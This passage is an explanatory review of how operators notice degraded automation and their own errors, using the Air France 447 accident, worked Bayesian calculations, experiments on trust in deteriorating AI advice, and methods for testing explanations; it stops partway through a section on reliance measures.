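# Explanations that help human operators detect changed automation capabilities and their own errors

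## What must an operator notice when automation changes?

Automated systems now do much of the moment-to-moment work of flying aircraft, running industrial plants and steering vehicles, while a person supervises and can correct the system or take over from it. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, calls this person the operator. (Aviation documents often use the same word for the airline.) This arrangement works only while the operator has roughly the right expectations of the system. A fault, meaning a defect in part of the system such as a blocked sensor, can make those expectations false. The automation may keep running but do less than before, or do it less dependably, and the operator has to notice the change and act on it, sometimes within seconds.

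Designers can try to help by giving operators an explanation, meaning information about why the system acts as it does or what it can and cannot do. The loss of an Air France airliner in 2009 is a good case for studying what such an explanation would have to include, because the flight recorders survived and investigators could compare what the pilots saw with what the aircraft was doing.

### Air France flight 447

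On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation agency, reconstructs the last few minutes almost second by second.

The trouble began with the Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Computers calculate an airliner's airspeed from the pressure in these tubes and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes feeding three separate measuring systems, so a single bad probe normally shows up as a disagreement with the other two. At ten past two in the morning, in cloud at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably obstructed all three within seconds of each other. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The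 captain had just gone to rest, leaving one copilot flying and the other monitoring.

On the A330, computers translate the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called the control law. Under "normal law", the computers keep the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, below the value at which the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. But this protection depends on a believable airspeed. The computers ordinarily use the middle of the three measured values, and if it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to "alternate law", which has no stall protection, only a stall warning. The computers switched to alternate law at 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnected at the same moment, and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected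 a few seconds later.

The probes soon cleared, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the three displayed speeds agreed again. But the control law stayed in alternate until the end of the flight. After a brief measuring error, the aircraft could now stall, which it could not do before. This is a capability change, meaning a lasting difference in which tasks a system can do or how reliably it does them.

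The flying pilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot called out that they had lost the speeds, and then "alternate law protections". He read out messages in no clear order, noticed that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot eased the nose down, but not enough, and the aircraft kept climbing towards 38,000 feet and losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the BEA, neither copilot ever referred to it. The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain came back, at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It struck the sea at 2:14:28.

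The blocked probes did not make this outcome inevitable. The BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds with no input from the flying pilot. The aircraft rolled gradually to the left, and its pitch and altitude changed only slightly.

### What the displays showed and left out

The A330 shows faults on a central screen, the ECAM (Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitoring), which has seven lines for messages. Airlines train their pilots to bring the flight path under control before reading the ECAM. The table lists the main signals the crew received, as the BEA describes them.

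| Signal in the cockpit | Information it carried | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot-off message and warning sound | The autopilot had disconnected | The reason: the measured speeds disagreed |
| Alternate-law message with the words "PROT LOST" | Some protections had gone | Which ones had gone and which remained |
| Speed-limit line on the ECAM | A maximum speed | A minimum speed |
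| Flight director (guidance bars on the main display) | The pitch to fly | That the bars, after vanishing and returning, had a new target: a climb of 1,400 feet a minute |
| Stall warning (synthetic voice and a cricket sound) | The angle of attack was too high | The angle itself, which the A330 does not display to pilots |

Other indications partly filled several of the gaps. A small red flag beside the speed scale marked the loss of the speed limits, and a line of text at the top of the display gave the flight director's current mode. The BEA thinks pilots under heavy workload would have had difficulty reading that line.

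The most telling omission is in the first row. The check that triggered alternate law is designed to detect the obstruction of several Pitot probes, so its result was close to a diagnosis, but the ECAM listed only the consequences (autopilot off, autothrust off, alternate law). The messages also replaced one another quickly as their priorities changed. The BEA suggests that the impression of many failures at once made it harder for the pilots to connect the event with the one procedure that fitted it, unreliable airspeed. Their simulator session a few months earlier had not prepared them for this, because the speeds in that exercise went wrong without any ECAM messages.

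The BEA compared reports from crews in seventeen similar events. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely turned to the unreliable-airspeed procedure and often thought the stall warning inconsistent with what they saw, which is good evidence that the confusion was not unique to flight 447. But in the earlier incidents that the investigators examined, pilots generally held their cruise attitude or descended, and no comparable loss of control followed. The missing diagnosis was therefore not enough to cause the accident on its own. The BEA's account also includes startle, a lack of practice in hand-flying at high altitude and poor communication between the two copilots.

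### Beliefs that go out of date

An operator's mental model is their set of beliefs about how a system works and what it can do. The BEA suggests that the flying pilot may have held the common belief that an A330 cannot stall. That belief is correct under normal law, but it became false at 2:10:05, when the control law changed. He would then have had to revise it from the words "alternate law" and "PROT LOST". Whether he held the belief remains conjecture, because the recorders stored his inputs and words but not his reasoning.

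Mental models matter because they determine how much people rely on the automation. That reliance is judged against the automation's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output or action, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both probably occurred within the same minute on Flight 447. The flying pilot seems to have followed the guidance bars, which were directing him to climb when the aircraft needed to descend, and to have discounted the stall warning, which was correct. Advice to trust the automation less would have helped him with the bars but made his response to the warning worse.

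A further concept describes what a person grasps about the situation from moment to moment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed the most widely used definition of situation awareness in 1995, and Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, build on it. It has three levels:

1. Perception: the person notices the relevant facts.
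2. Comprehension: the person understands what they mean.
3. Projection: the person anticipates what will happen next.

The crew of flight 447 had partly reached the first level within eleven seconds, since the monitoring pilot had named both the lost speeds and the alternate law. Comprehension would have meant seeing that the lost speeds had caused the change to alternate law, and that the aircraft could now stall. Projection would have meant seeing that a steep climb in thin air would use up the remaining speed in well under a minute. In cruise at Mach 0.8, by the BEA's figures, only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack separate normal flight from the stall warning. Nothing the crew said shows that they reached either of the higher levels, and a person can read out a message correctly without understanding it. Endsley also devised a way to measure situation awareness by comparing an operator's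 beliefs with the actual situation.

### Three different things to detect

For an operator, "noticing that something is wrong" can mean at least three things, and each requires a different comparison.

One task is to detect a single wrong output by comparing what the system shows or does with some independent indication of the facts. Both copilots did this when the displayed speed fell from 275 knots to 60 in a steady cruise. Such a fall is not credible, and each of them remarked on the speed display.

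An operator must also detect changes in capability, which means comparing the system as it is now with the system as it was. One wrong output is weak evidence of a change, because good systems also make mistakes. A hypothetical system might be right in 95 cases out of 100 normally, and in 80 out of 100 after a fault. Any single output is then four times as likely to be wrong after the fault. An operator who put the chance of a fault at 1 per cent before seeing an error should put it at about 4 per cent afterwards. Correct outputs don't prove that the system is sound either, since the degraded system will get five cases in a row right about a third of the time.

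An operator who knows that an instrument is faulty may still miss what else depends on it. In 1996 the captain of a Birgenair Boeing 757 saw during the take-off run that his speed display was not working. The copilot's display was working, and the captain continued the take-off. According to the BEA's summary of the case, the captain's display rose to a false 350 knots during the climb, and the autopilot responded by raising the nose and the automatic throttle by reducing thrust. The crew, who had noticed the faulty display before leaving the ground, disconnected the autopilot only once the aircraft was losing speed and height, and it crashed into the sea.

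Automation can also lose a capability without any output looking wrong. Stall protection has no visible effect in ordinary flight, so neither does its loss. The BEA notes that alternate law hardly changes how an A330 responds in pitch. In 2008, the crew of an XL Airways Germany Airbus A320 improvised a demonstration of the same kind of protection. Blocked angle-of-attack sensors prevented the protection from triggering, and the crew lost control of the aircraft.

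Third, an operator may have to detect his or her own error, which means comparing an action or diagnosis with what the situation called for. The evidence can look just like a fault in the machine. The flying pilot of flight 447 said, "I don't have control of the plane at all", but the aircraft was responding to the pilots' inputs. When the BEA recalculated how the control surfaces should have moved in response to those inputs, the results matched the recorded movements to the end of the flight.

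Feedback can even reinforce an operator's error. The A330's computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the stall warning then stops. Flight 447 was so deeply stalled that this happened repeatedly. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying reacted to the renewed warning by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

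Success at one of these tasks can also lead to failure at another. The monitoring pilot knew that the speed on his colleague's display was wrong, so he switched that display to a different source. But the original source was about to become valid again, so the switch left a false speed on the flying pilot's display for longer. The monitoring pilot had no easy way to see that his correction was a mistake.

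### Alarms, explanations and silent faults

A silent fault is one that the system does not report, often because it has not detected it. The 2008 A320 crew faced a fault of this kind, as did the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX when its software acted on a single bad sensor. The blocked probes of flight 447 are an intermediate case. The computers detected the problem and reacted to it, but they notified the crew only of the reaction and not of the cause. For the operator, a fault that the system detects but does not name is nearly as hard to diagnose as an undetected one. For the designer, the detected fault is different because the information already exists and only needs to reach the operator, whereas for an undetected fault someone must first find a way to produce it.

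A second distinction is between alarms, which signal that something has changed, and explanations, which tell the operator what changed, why, and what the system can no longer do. On Flight 447, another alert, the "C-chord", sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and the BEA believes that this noise affected how the crew responded. Alarms are still necessary, because the BEA's first condition for a timely response is that the signs of a problem be striking enough to pull the crew away from whatever they are doing. The signs must also be credible, and the crew must be able to identify the problem quickly. A loud alarm can meet the first condition, but it meets the last only if it has a single possible cause, and an autopilot can disconnect for many reasons.

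Operators can sometimes respond well without waiting for an explanation. Pilots memorize the emergency actions for unreliable airspeed so that they can set a safe pitch and thrust by reflex and work out the cause afterwards. In a fast emergency, following an explanation takes attention that the operator also needs for staying in control.

Researchers in different fields use "explanation" somewhat differently. In explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, Sanneman and Shah adopt Gunning and Aha's (2019) definition of an explainable system as one that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. An explanation is then whatever information people need to infer these things, including details of the system's inputs, model and outputs. Sanneman and Shah sort explanations by Endsley's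 three levels: what the system did, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case.

Human-factors researchers more often use the word "transparency", meaning the degree to which an interface shows the system's state, reasoning, limits and expected results. In 2014, Chen and colleagues published a model that uses the levels of situation awareness to determine what a display should show about an automated agent. Papers on explainable AI often give greater user trust as their motive, whereas human-factors researchers, whose tradition Sanneman and Shah follow, tend to aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can actually do. They also warn that irrelevant or excessive information adds to workload and can make performance worse. The quick succession of accurate messages on flight 447's ECAM fits that warning.

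Sanneman and Shah's explainable-AI framework fits capability changes less neatly than single decisions. Its "why" level concerns a particular action or decision, such as why a classifier labelled a scan as it did. The fact that mattered most on flight 447 applied to every input the pilots would make for the rest of the flight, and an explanation of any single output, however accurate, would not have included it.

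## Why do operators miss a drop in reliability?

One wrong output is only weak evidence that reliability has fallen, so even a perfectly attentive operator needs time to detect a drop. Real operators take longer or never notice, and experiments with physicians, control-room crews and paid volunteers give some idea of why.

### How much evidence a drop leaves

A system might get 90 per cent of its cases right, but only 60 per cent after a silent fault. The operator checks outputs one at a time to work out which rate now applies. An error is four times as likely after the fault (0.4 against 0.1), so by Bayes' rule each error found multiplies the odds of a fault by four. A correct output is less likely after the fault (0.6 against 0.9), so each one multiplies the odds by two thirds.

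Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians usually take natural logarithms of these factors and measure the evidence in units called nats. An error adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39 nats, to the case for a fault, and a correct output takes away 0.41. Once the fault has happened, six outputs in ten are correct and four are wrong, which makes the average gain from each checked output:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 ≈ 0.31 nats

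This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two hypotheses apart.

Suppose an operator starts out thinking a fault is as likely as not and will act once the odds reach 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and each checked output adds an average of 0.31 to the log odds, so the operator needs to check about ten outputs. If the operator checks only one output in ten, the system will produce about a hundred outputs in that time, including some forty errors, of which the operator will have seen about four.

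Chance can make detection take much longer. Four errors in ten checks put the odds at about 22 to 1 in favour of a fault, but three put them below 4 to 1, and two make a fault slightly less likely than not. The degraded system will make three or fewer errors in ten outputs about 38 per cent of the time.

The figures are also optimistic. They assume that the operator knows both rates in advance, knows when to start counting and forgets nothing. They also assume that errors are independent, but a real fault may affect only one kind of case, and an operator who rarely checks that kind is unlikely to notice. The figures start from even odds that a fault has occurred, though real faults are usually less likely than that. Finally, many operators have no correct answers to check against, so they rely on their own judgment, which may be wrong. The table shows how the calculation changes when some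 of these conditions change.

| Situation | Evidence per checked output (nats) | Checked outputs needed for 20 to 1 | Total outputs if the operator checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability falls from 90% to 60%, even odds at the start | 0.31 | 10 | 100 |
| Same fall, but the operator starts by giving a fault a 1% chance | 0.31 | 24 | 240 |
| Same fall, even odds, but the operator's own judgement is right only 80% of the time | 0.075 | 40 | 400 |
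| Reliability falls from 95% to 80%, even odds | 0.14 | 21 | 210 |
| Reliability falls from 90% to 85%, even odds | 0.012 | 245 | 2,450 |

It would be unfair to blame an operator for missing the fall in the last row. The row with the fallible operator matters most for what follows. It describes a yes-or-no task in which the operator's mistakes are independent of the system's. This operator can observe only disagreement with the system, which rises from 26 per cent of cases to 44 per cent. Much of that disagreement comes from the operator's own errors, and each check provides only a quarter of the evidence that an answer key would.

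### Attention and the lumberjack dispute

How many outputs an operator checks depends on their other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency, which roughly means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Its model gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice instead of looking for information oneself.

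Seen this way, complacency is partly sensible. An operator with several manual jobs and one automated system that has run well for months gains little from watching it. But an operator who checks only as often as a reliable system requires will be slow to find evidence that the system has become less reliable and needs more checking. If the operator in the first row of the table drifts from checking one output in ten to one in fifty, the typical delay grows from about 100 outputs to nearly 500.

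If people pay less attention to automation the more it does for them, then more automation should leave them worse off when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this prediction the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its best-known defenders, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that a higher degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. When it fails, they argue, performance suffers more because the operator has lost situation awareness. Their example is a system that helps surgeons orient themselves inside the body. The more of the job it takes over, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be when it works, and the more its errors should harm their work.

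The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It found both the predicted benefits and the predicted drawbacks of more automation. The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Wickens and colleagues concede that hardly any of the experiments had tested real operators in complex workplaces.

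Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to fill that gap. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different amounts of automated help. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot predict performance in them.

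The reply from Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the meta-analysis, makes five objections. By far the most important is that the simulated failure was a valve that did not close, not a failure of the automation. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews to test the plant's pressure relief system. It kept working, so it is unsurprising that more help from it did no harm. A proper test, they argue, would have removed the procedure system without warning or had it suggest wrong steps.

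They also object to how awareness was measured. Jamieson and Skraaning asked crews how important various plant parameters were at a given moment, but an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of being "out of the loop" did move in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

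These objections are strong enough that the simulator study cannot refute the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that the effect holds in a control room, which Wickens and colleagues themselves call an open question. The dispute also doesn't quite address a drop in reliability. The performance losses in the meta-analysis came from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. Those experiments tested whether people were ready to take over, not whether they would have noticed a system that kept running but was wrong more often.

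### Physicians and a failing heart-sound classifier

People miss a drop in reliability even when the task makes them examine every case, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The paper calls all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

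The researchers first told participants that the system had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the system's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording themselves first and could then revise their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

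The drop from 90 to 60 per cent matches the worked example, and the second block contained the same four errors in ten, which bring an operator with an answer key to about 22 to 1 in favour of a drop. By the end of the third block, that operator would have reached roughly 3,000 to 1. But as the paper describes the procedure, participants were never told which classifications were correct. If their own judgement had been right 80 per cent of the time (a round figure for illustration, not a result), their disagreements with the automation would on average have given them weak evidence for most of the experiment (only about 7 to 1 after the third block) and strong evidence after the fourth (about 280 to 1).

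Afterwards, only six participants (12.5 per cent) reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5 per cent. Both figures appear to rest on free-text answers, which two researchers coded with only moderate initial agreement, so they are approximate. They also depend on what participants remembered and chose to mention.

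| Measure (both groups together) | First block (system 90% right) | Last block (system 0% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final classifications | 81.45% | 58.33% |
| Confidence in own classification (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

At least some of the fall in accuracy must be due to over-reliance. In the group that classified first, unassisted accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but from the second block on, participants did worse with the system than without it. In the first block, participants relied on the system too little, getting only 81 per cent right when it was 90 per cent reliable.

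In the last block, the system was wrong in all ten cases. There were only two possible answers, so every correct final classification contradicted the system's advice. Participants classified 58 per cent of the cases correctly on average, which means they went against the advice in nearly six cases out of ten. Although they were detecting many of the wrong outputs, most reported no change in the system, even when asked. A person can settle each disagreement on its merits without keeping the running count that would reveal a trend.

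Participants may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the disagreements. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust. In the group that classified first, even confidence reported before seeing the recommendation fell across the blocks, although accuracy at that stage did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the machine's. That would be reasonable for anyone who believed the figure, because a moderately confident person who keeps disagreeing with an adviser known to be right 96 times in 100 is usually wrong. But the figure was out of date, like the flying pilot's presumed belief about stalls on flight 447.

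Making people classify the sound before they saw the system's advice did not help. Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to protect performance, but in the last block the group that classified first got 52 per cent right, close to chance, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the advice first. The drop in trust did not differ reliably between the groups. Eight people in the group that classified first noticed the decline in reliability when asked, compared with ten in the other group. Everyone received the same introduction to the system and the same pictures of the sound, and no group got an explanation of individual recommendations or of the system's limits. Schlicker and colleagues propose explanations and uncertainty indicators as possible aids but did not test them.

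Several features of the design limit how far the results generalize. Reliability only decreased, and in the same order for everyone, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the trends. The last block combined total failure with mismatched sound and picture, and either could have produced that block's result. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. A clinic would supply more cues, but also more distractions and less time per case. Experience made no difference to the results, so there is little reason to think that senior staff would have caught the fault.

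### First impressions persist

If operators missed drops in reliability mainly because they lacked the correct answers, supplying those answers should solve the problem. In the earliest of a series of relevant experiments on gradually changing reliability, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) gave one group an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, and another group an aid whose reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving.

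Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar experiment online and analysed data from 80 participants. On each trial, people saw a grid of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, decided which colour was more common, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final answer. Reliability changed by ten percentage points every 50 trials. This time trust stayed level in both groups, and ratings did not differ between people whose aid was improving and people whose aid was deteriorating.

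When the aid disagreed with them, people with the improving aid became slightly more willing to switch to its answer, and people with the deteriorating aid became slightly less willing. The two trends differed significantly, but each was only two or three percentage points per block, and neither was statistically significant by itself. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on a system can change while trust stays the same. An operator might therefore adapt slightly to a decline without being able to report it.

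Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability, which they also count as a sign of adaptation. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy would follow reliability even if nobody noticed a change. For example, a person might be right 70 per cent of the time alone and accept the aid's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements. Without any change in behaviour, that person would be correct 82 per cent of the time with a perfect aid and 62 per cent of the time with an aid that is right 50 per cent of the time.

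These participants never learned whether they had been right, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a version that showed people the true answer after every trial. In the terms of the calculation above, they could check every output without error. In the group whose aid started out 100 per cent reliable, a single mistake was enough to prove that it was no longer perfect, and by the last block it was wrong half the time.

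Trust still did not change detectably in either group over the 300 trials. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with an unreliable one. By the end, the first group trusted an aid that was 50 per cent reliable more than the second group trusted one that was 100 per cent reliable. Holland and Neyedli think that people judge the automation early and then pay less critical attention to how it performs. Accuracy also fell more steeply with the deteriorating aid than it rose with the improving one, which they interpret as over-reliance by people whose first impression was good.

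This is the most direct evidence that first impressions persist, but there are reasons for caution. The statistical test of the difference between the groups appears to count repeated ratings from the same 80 people as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system", and people may answer that from a general attitude even when they know the aid has got worse. Nobody asked them to estimate its reliability. The pattern of trust also differed across the three experiments. It fell in both groups in the first, stayed steady at about the same level in both groups in the second, and stayed steady at different levels in the third. Trust did not rise with an improving aid in any of them.

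### When the operator's own decisions shape the evidence

In the colour task, people received feedback whatever they chose. Many operators, however, see only the results of their own actions, which can make a bad system look good. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied such a case with 223 physicians in two online experiments. The system was wrong throughout, so there was no drop to detect. But the experiments show how poorly people may learn from outcomes that contradict a system, and operators must learn from such outcomes to detect a drop.

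Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless.

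| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look correct. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 per cent of that group would have recovered overall, compared with about 48 per cent of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. But on average only about three of the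 30 "highly sensitive" patients went without the drug, so physicians had almost no data for the untreated comparison.

That mechanism cannot explain the second experiment, where the same share of patients recovered under both labels, whether or not they received the drug. The physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective, and more so for patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to a known illusion, in which people who often apply a treatment and often see recovery come to believe that one causes the other. Physicians who had given more doses tended to rate the drug higher. Only the first experiment measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither predicted how they prescribed.

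The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no patient histories, and work in a profession that teaches people to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label was therefore a fair starting point, but it does not excuse the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The participants came from an online panel and reported their own profession. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suppose that most physicians assumed someone had. They expect that physicians would have taken the recoveries more seriously if the system had been labelled "experimental", but they did not test this.

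## How are explanations for operators tested?

The results of the experiments on falling reliability depended on whether researchers measured trust, reliance or reports of a change. Tests of explanations have the same problem, because operators may like an explanation without learning from it, or learn from it without changing their behavior.

According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), designers hope that users will find a good explanation satisfying and build a better mental model from it, and that the better model will lead to appropriate trust and better performance. The paper treats this sequence as a hypothesis, because any step may fail, and suggests separate measures for the explanation, the user's satisfaction, the mental model, trust and performance.

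### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

The easiest measure to collect is a questionnaire. On Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, users mark how much they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail". To check the scale, the researchers had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors, so the scale only had to detect large differences, and the result was still only marginally significant.

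Satisfaction is a feeling of understanding, and Hoffman and colleagues themselves point out that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The scale is especially weak for testing explanations of capability changes, because an explanation written for a working system will read just as well after a fault has made it false.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness, because higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) had people rate their trust in AI safety advice before and after using an explainable scam detector. Average trust rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5, and no participant's rating fell on any question. The paper calls this uniformity suspicious and treats the ratings only as a sign that people received the system well. The study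 also had no comparison group. By the standard of calibrated trust, which *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) applies to explanations, a good explanation should usually lower trust after a fault.

It is more useful to ask operators a question with a correct answer, such as how many of the next 20 outputs will be right. It also helps to ask about each function separately, because many faults affect only one. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a semi-autonomous car that drives well on highways and less well on city streets. A single rating of the car would not show that difference.

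Repeated questions about trust can also make people suspicious of a system they would not otherwise have doubted. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes an alternative, a slider that participants could move whenever their trust in a robot changed. The researchers never reset it between trials, because a reset might have prompted a rating. However, an untouched slider may mean either that trust was steady or that the participant forgot about the slider.

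### Testing what operators believe the system can do

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to draw out a person's mental model. In a prediction task, people see a test case, say what the system will do with it, and give their confidence and reasons. In a "glitch detector" task, people look for errors planted in an explanation. Other methods use diagrams, interviews or thinking aloud, which yield more detail but take much longer to analyse.

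They recommend using more than one method, because different methods can give different results. In one earlier study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect.

Researchers can test an explanation of a capability change by asking operators to predict which tasks the system can still do. Separate scores for lost and remaining functions show whether operators overestimate or underestimate what still works. Suppose a system has twelve functions and a fault disables four. An operator who hasn't noticed the fault says that all twelve still work and gets eight answers right, an overall score of 67 per cent, but is wrong about every lost function. One who thinks the whole system has failed gets all four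 lost functions right and all eight working ones wrong. On flight 447, such a test might have included whether the aircraft would still prevent a stall and whether it would still warn of one. Just after the change of control law, the correct answers were no and yes.

### Three measures of situation awareness

Researchers can measure situation awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at random moments, ask the operator questions about the current situation, and compare the answers with the simulator's records.

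Sanneman and Shah propose a version for explainable AI, with questions about the AI's behaviour. To choose the questions, researchers first list the operator's goals, then the decisions that each goal requires and the facts that each decision depends on. For an engineer supervising a planetary rover, Sanneman and Shah suggest one question at each level of awareness:

- perception: what is the current battery level?
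- comprehension: how much power does the rover need to reach the next location?
- projection: does it have enough to get there and carry out the science task?

An explanation could help the engineer answer the first question but leave them unable to answer the third, and an average score would hide that failure. Sanneman and Shah report that SAGAT is more sensitive and less biased than other measures of situation awareness, but they cite a review by Endsley, who devised SAGAT.

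SAGAT needs a simulator, and its questions can alert crews to what is being tested. A crew asked which control law is active will check it when the simulation resumes. Researchers can hide the important question among routine ones or save it for the last freeze.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators without freezing the task or hiding the displays. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when there is time. The delay before accepting measures workload, and the delay before answering indicates how readily the operator knows or can find the information. The method therefore credits operators who don't remember a value but know where to look. It's less suitable for testing whether an operator has noticed a fault, because looking up the answer may be how they discover it.

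The third method relies on self-rating. After the task, operators fill in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which combines ratings of how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available (the supply) and how well they understood what was going on:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Self-rating is quick, works outside a simulator and records how the task felt. But people cannot report a gap they don't know about. An operator who has missed a fault might rate understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 3 and supply at 5, for a score of 8 (6 − 3 + 5). A colleague who has noticed the fault and is struggling with it might give 4, 6 and 5, for a score of 3. An explanation that alerted people to the fault could therefore appear to reduce their situation awareness on this measure.

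### Separating justified from unjustified acceptance

Task performance measures whether explanations improve what the operator and system achieve together, but an average over all cases shows little about how operators handle faults. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment on remote patient monitoring in which accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 per cent. Performance collapsed when the predictions were badly wrong, even when the accompanying data did not support them. A test in which the AI was nearly always right would not have revealed this collapse.

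Splitting performance by whether the advice was right is better but still leaves a question open. When an operator gives a wrong answer that matches wrong advice, the advice may have misled them, or they may have been heading for that answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures justified acceptance, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures justified rejection:

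RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

RSR = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

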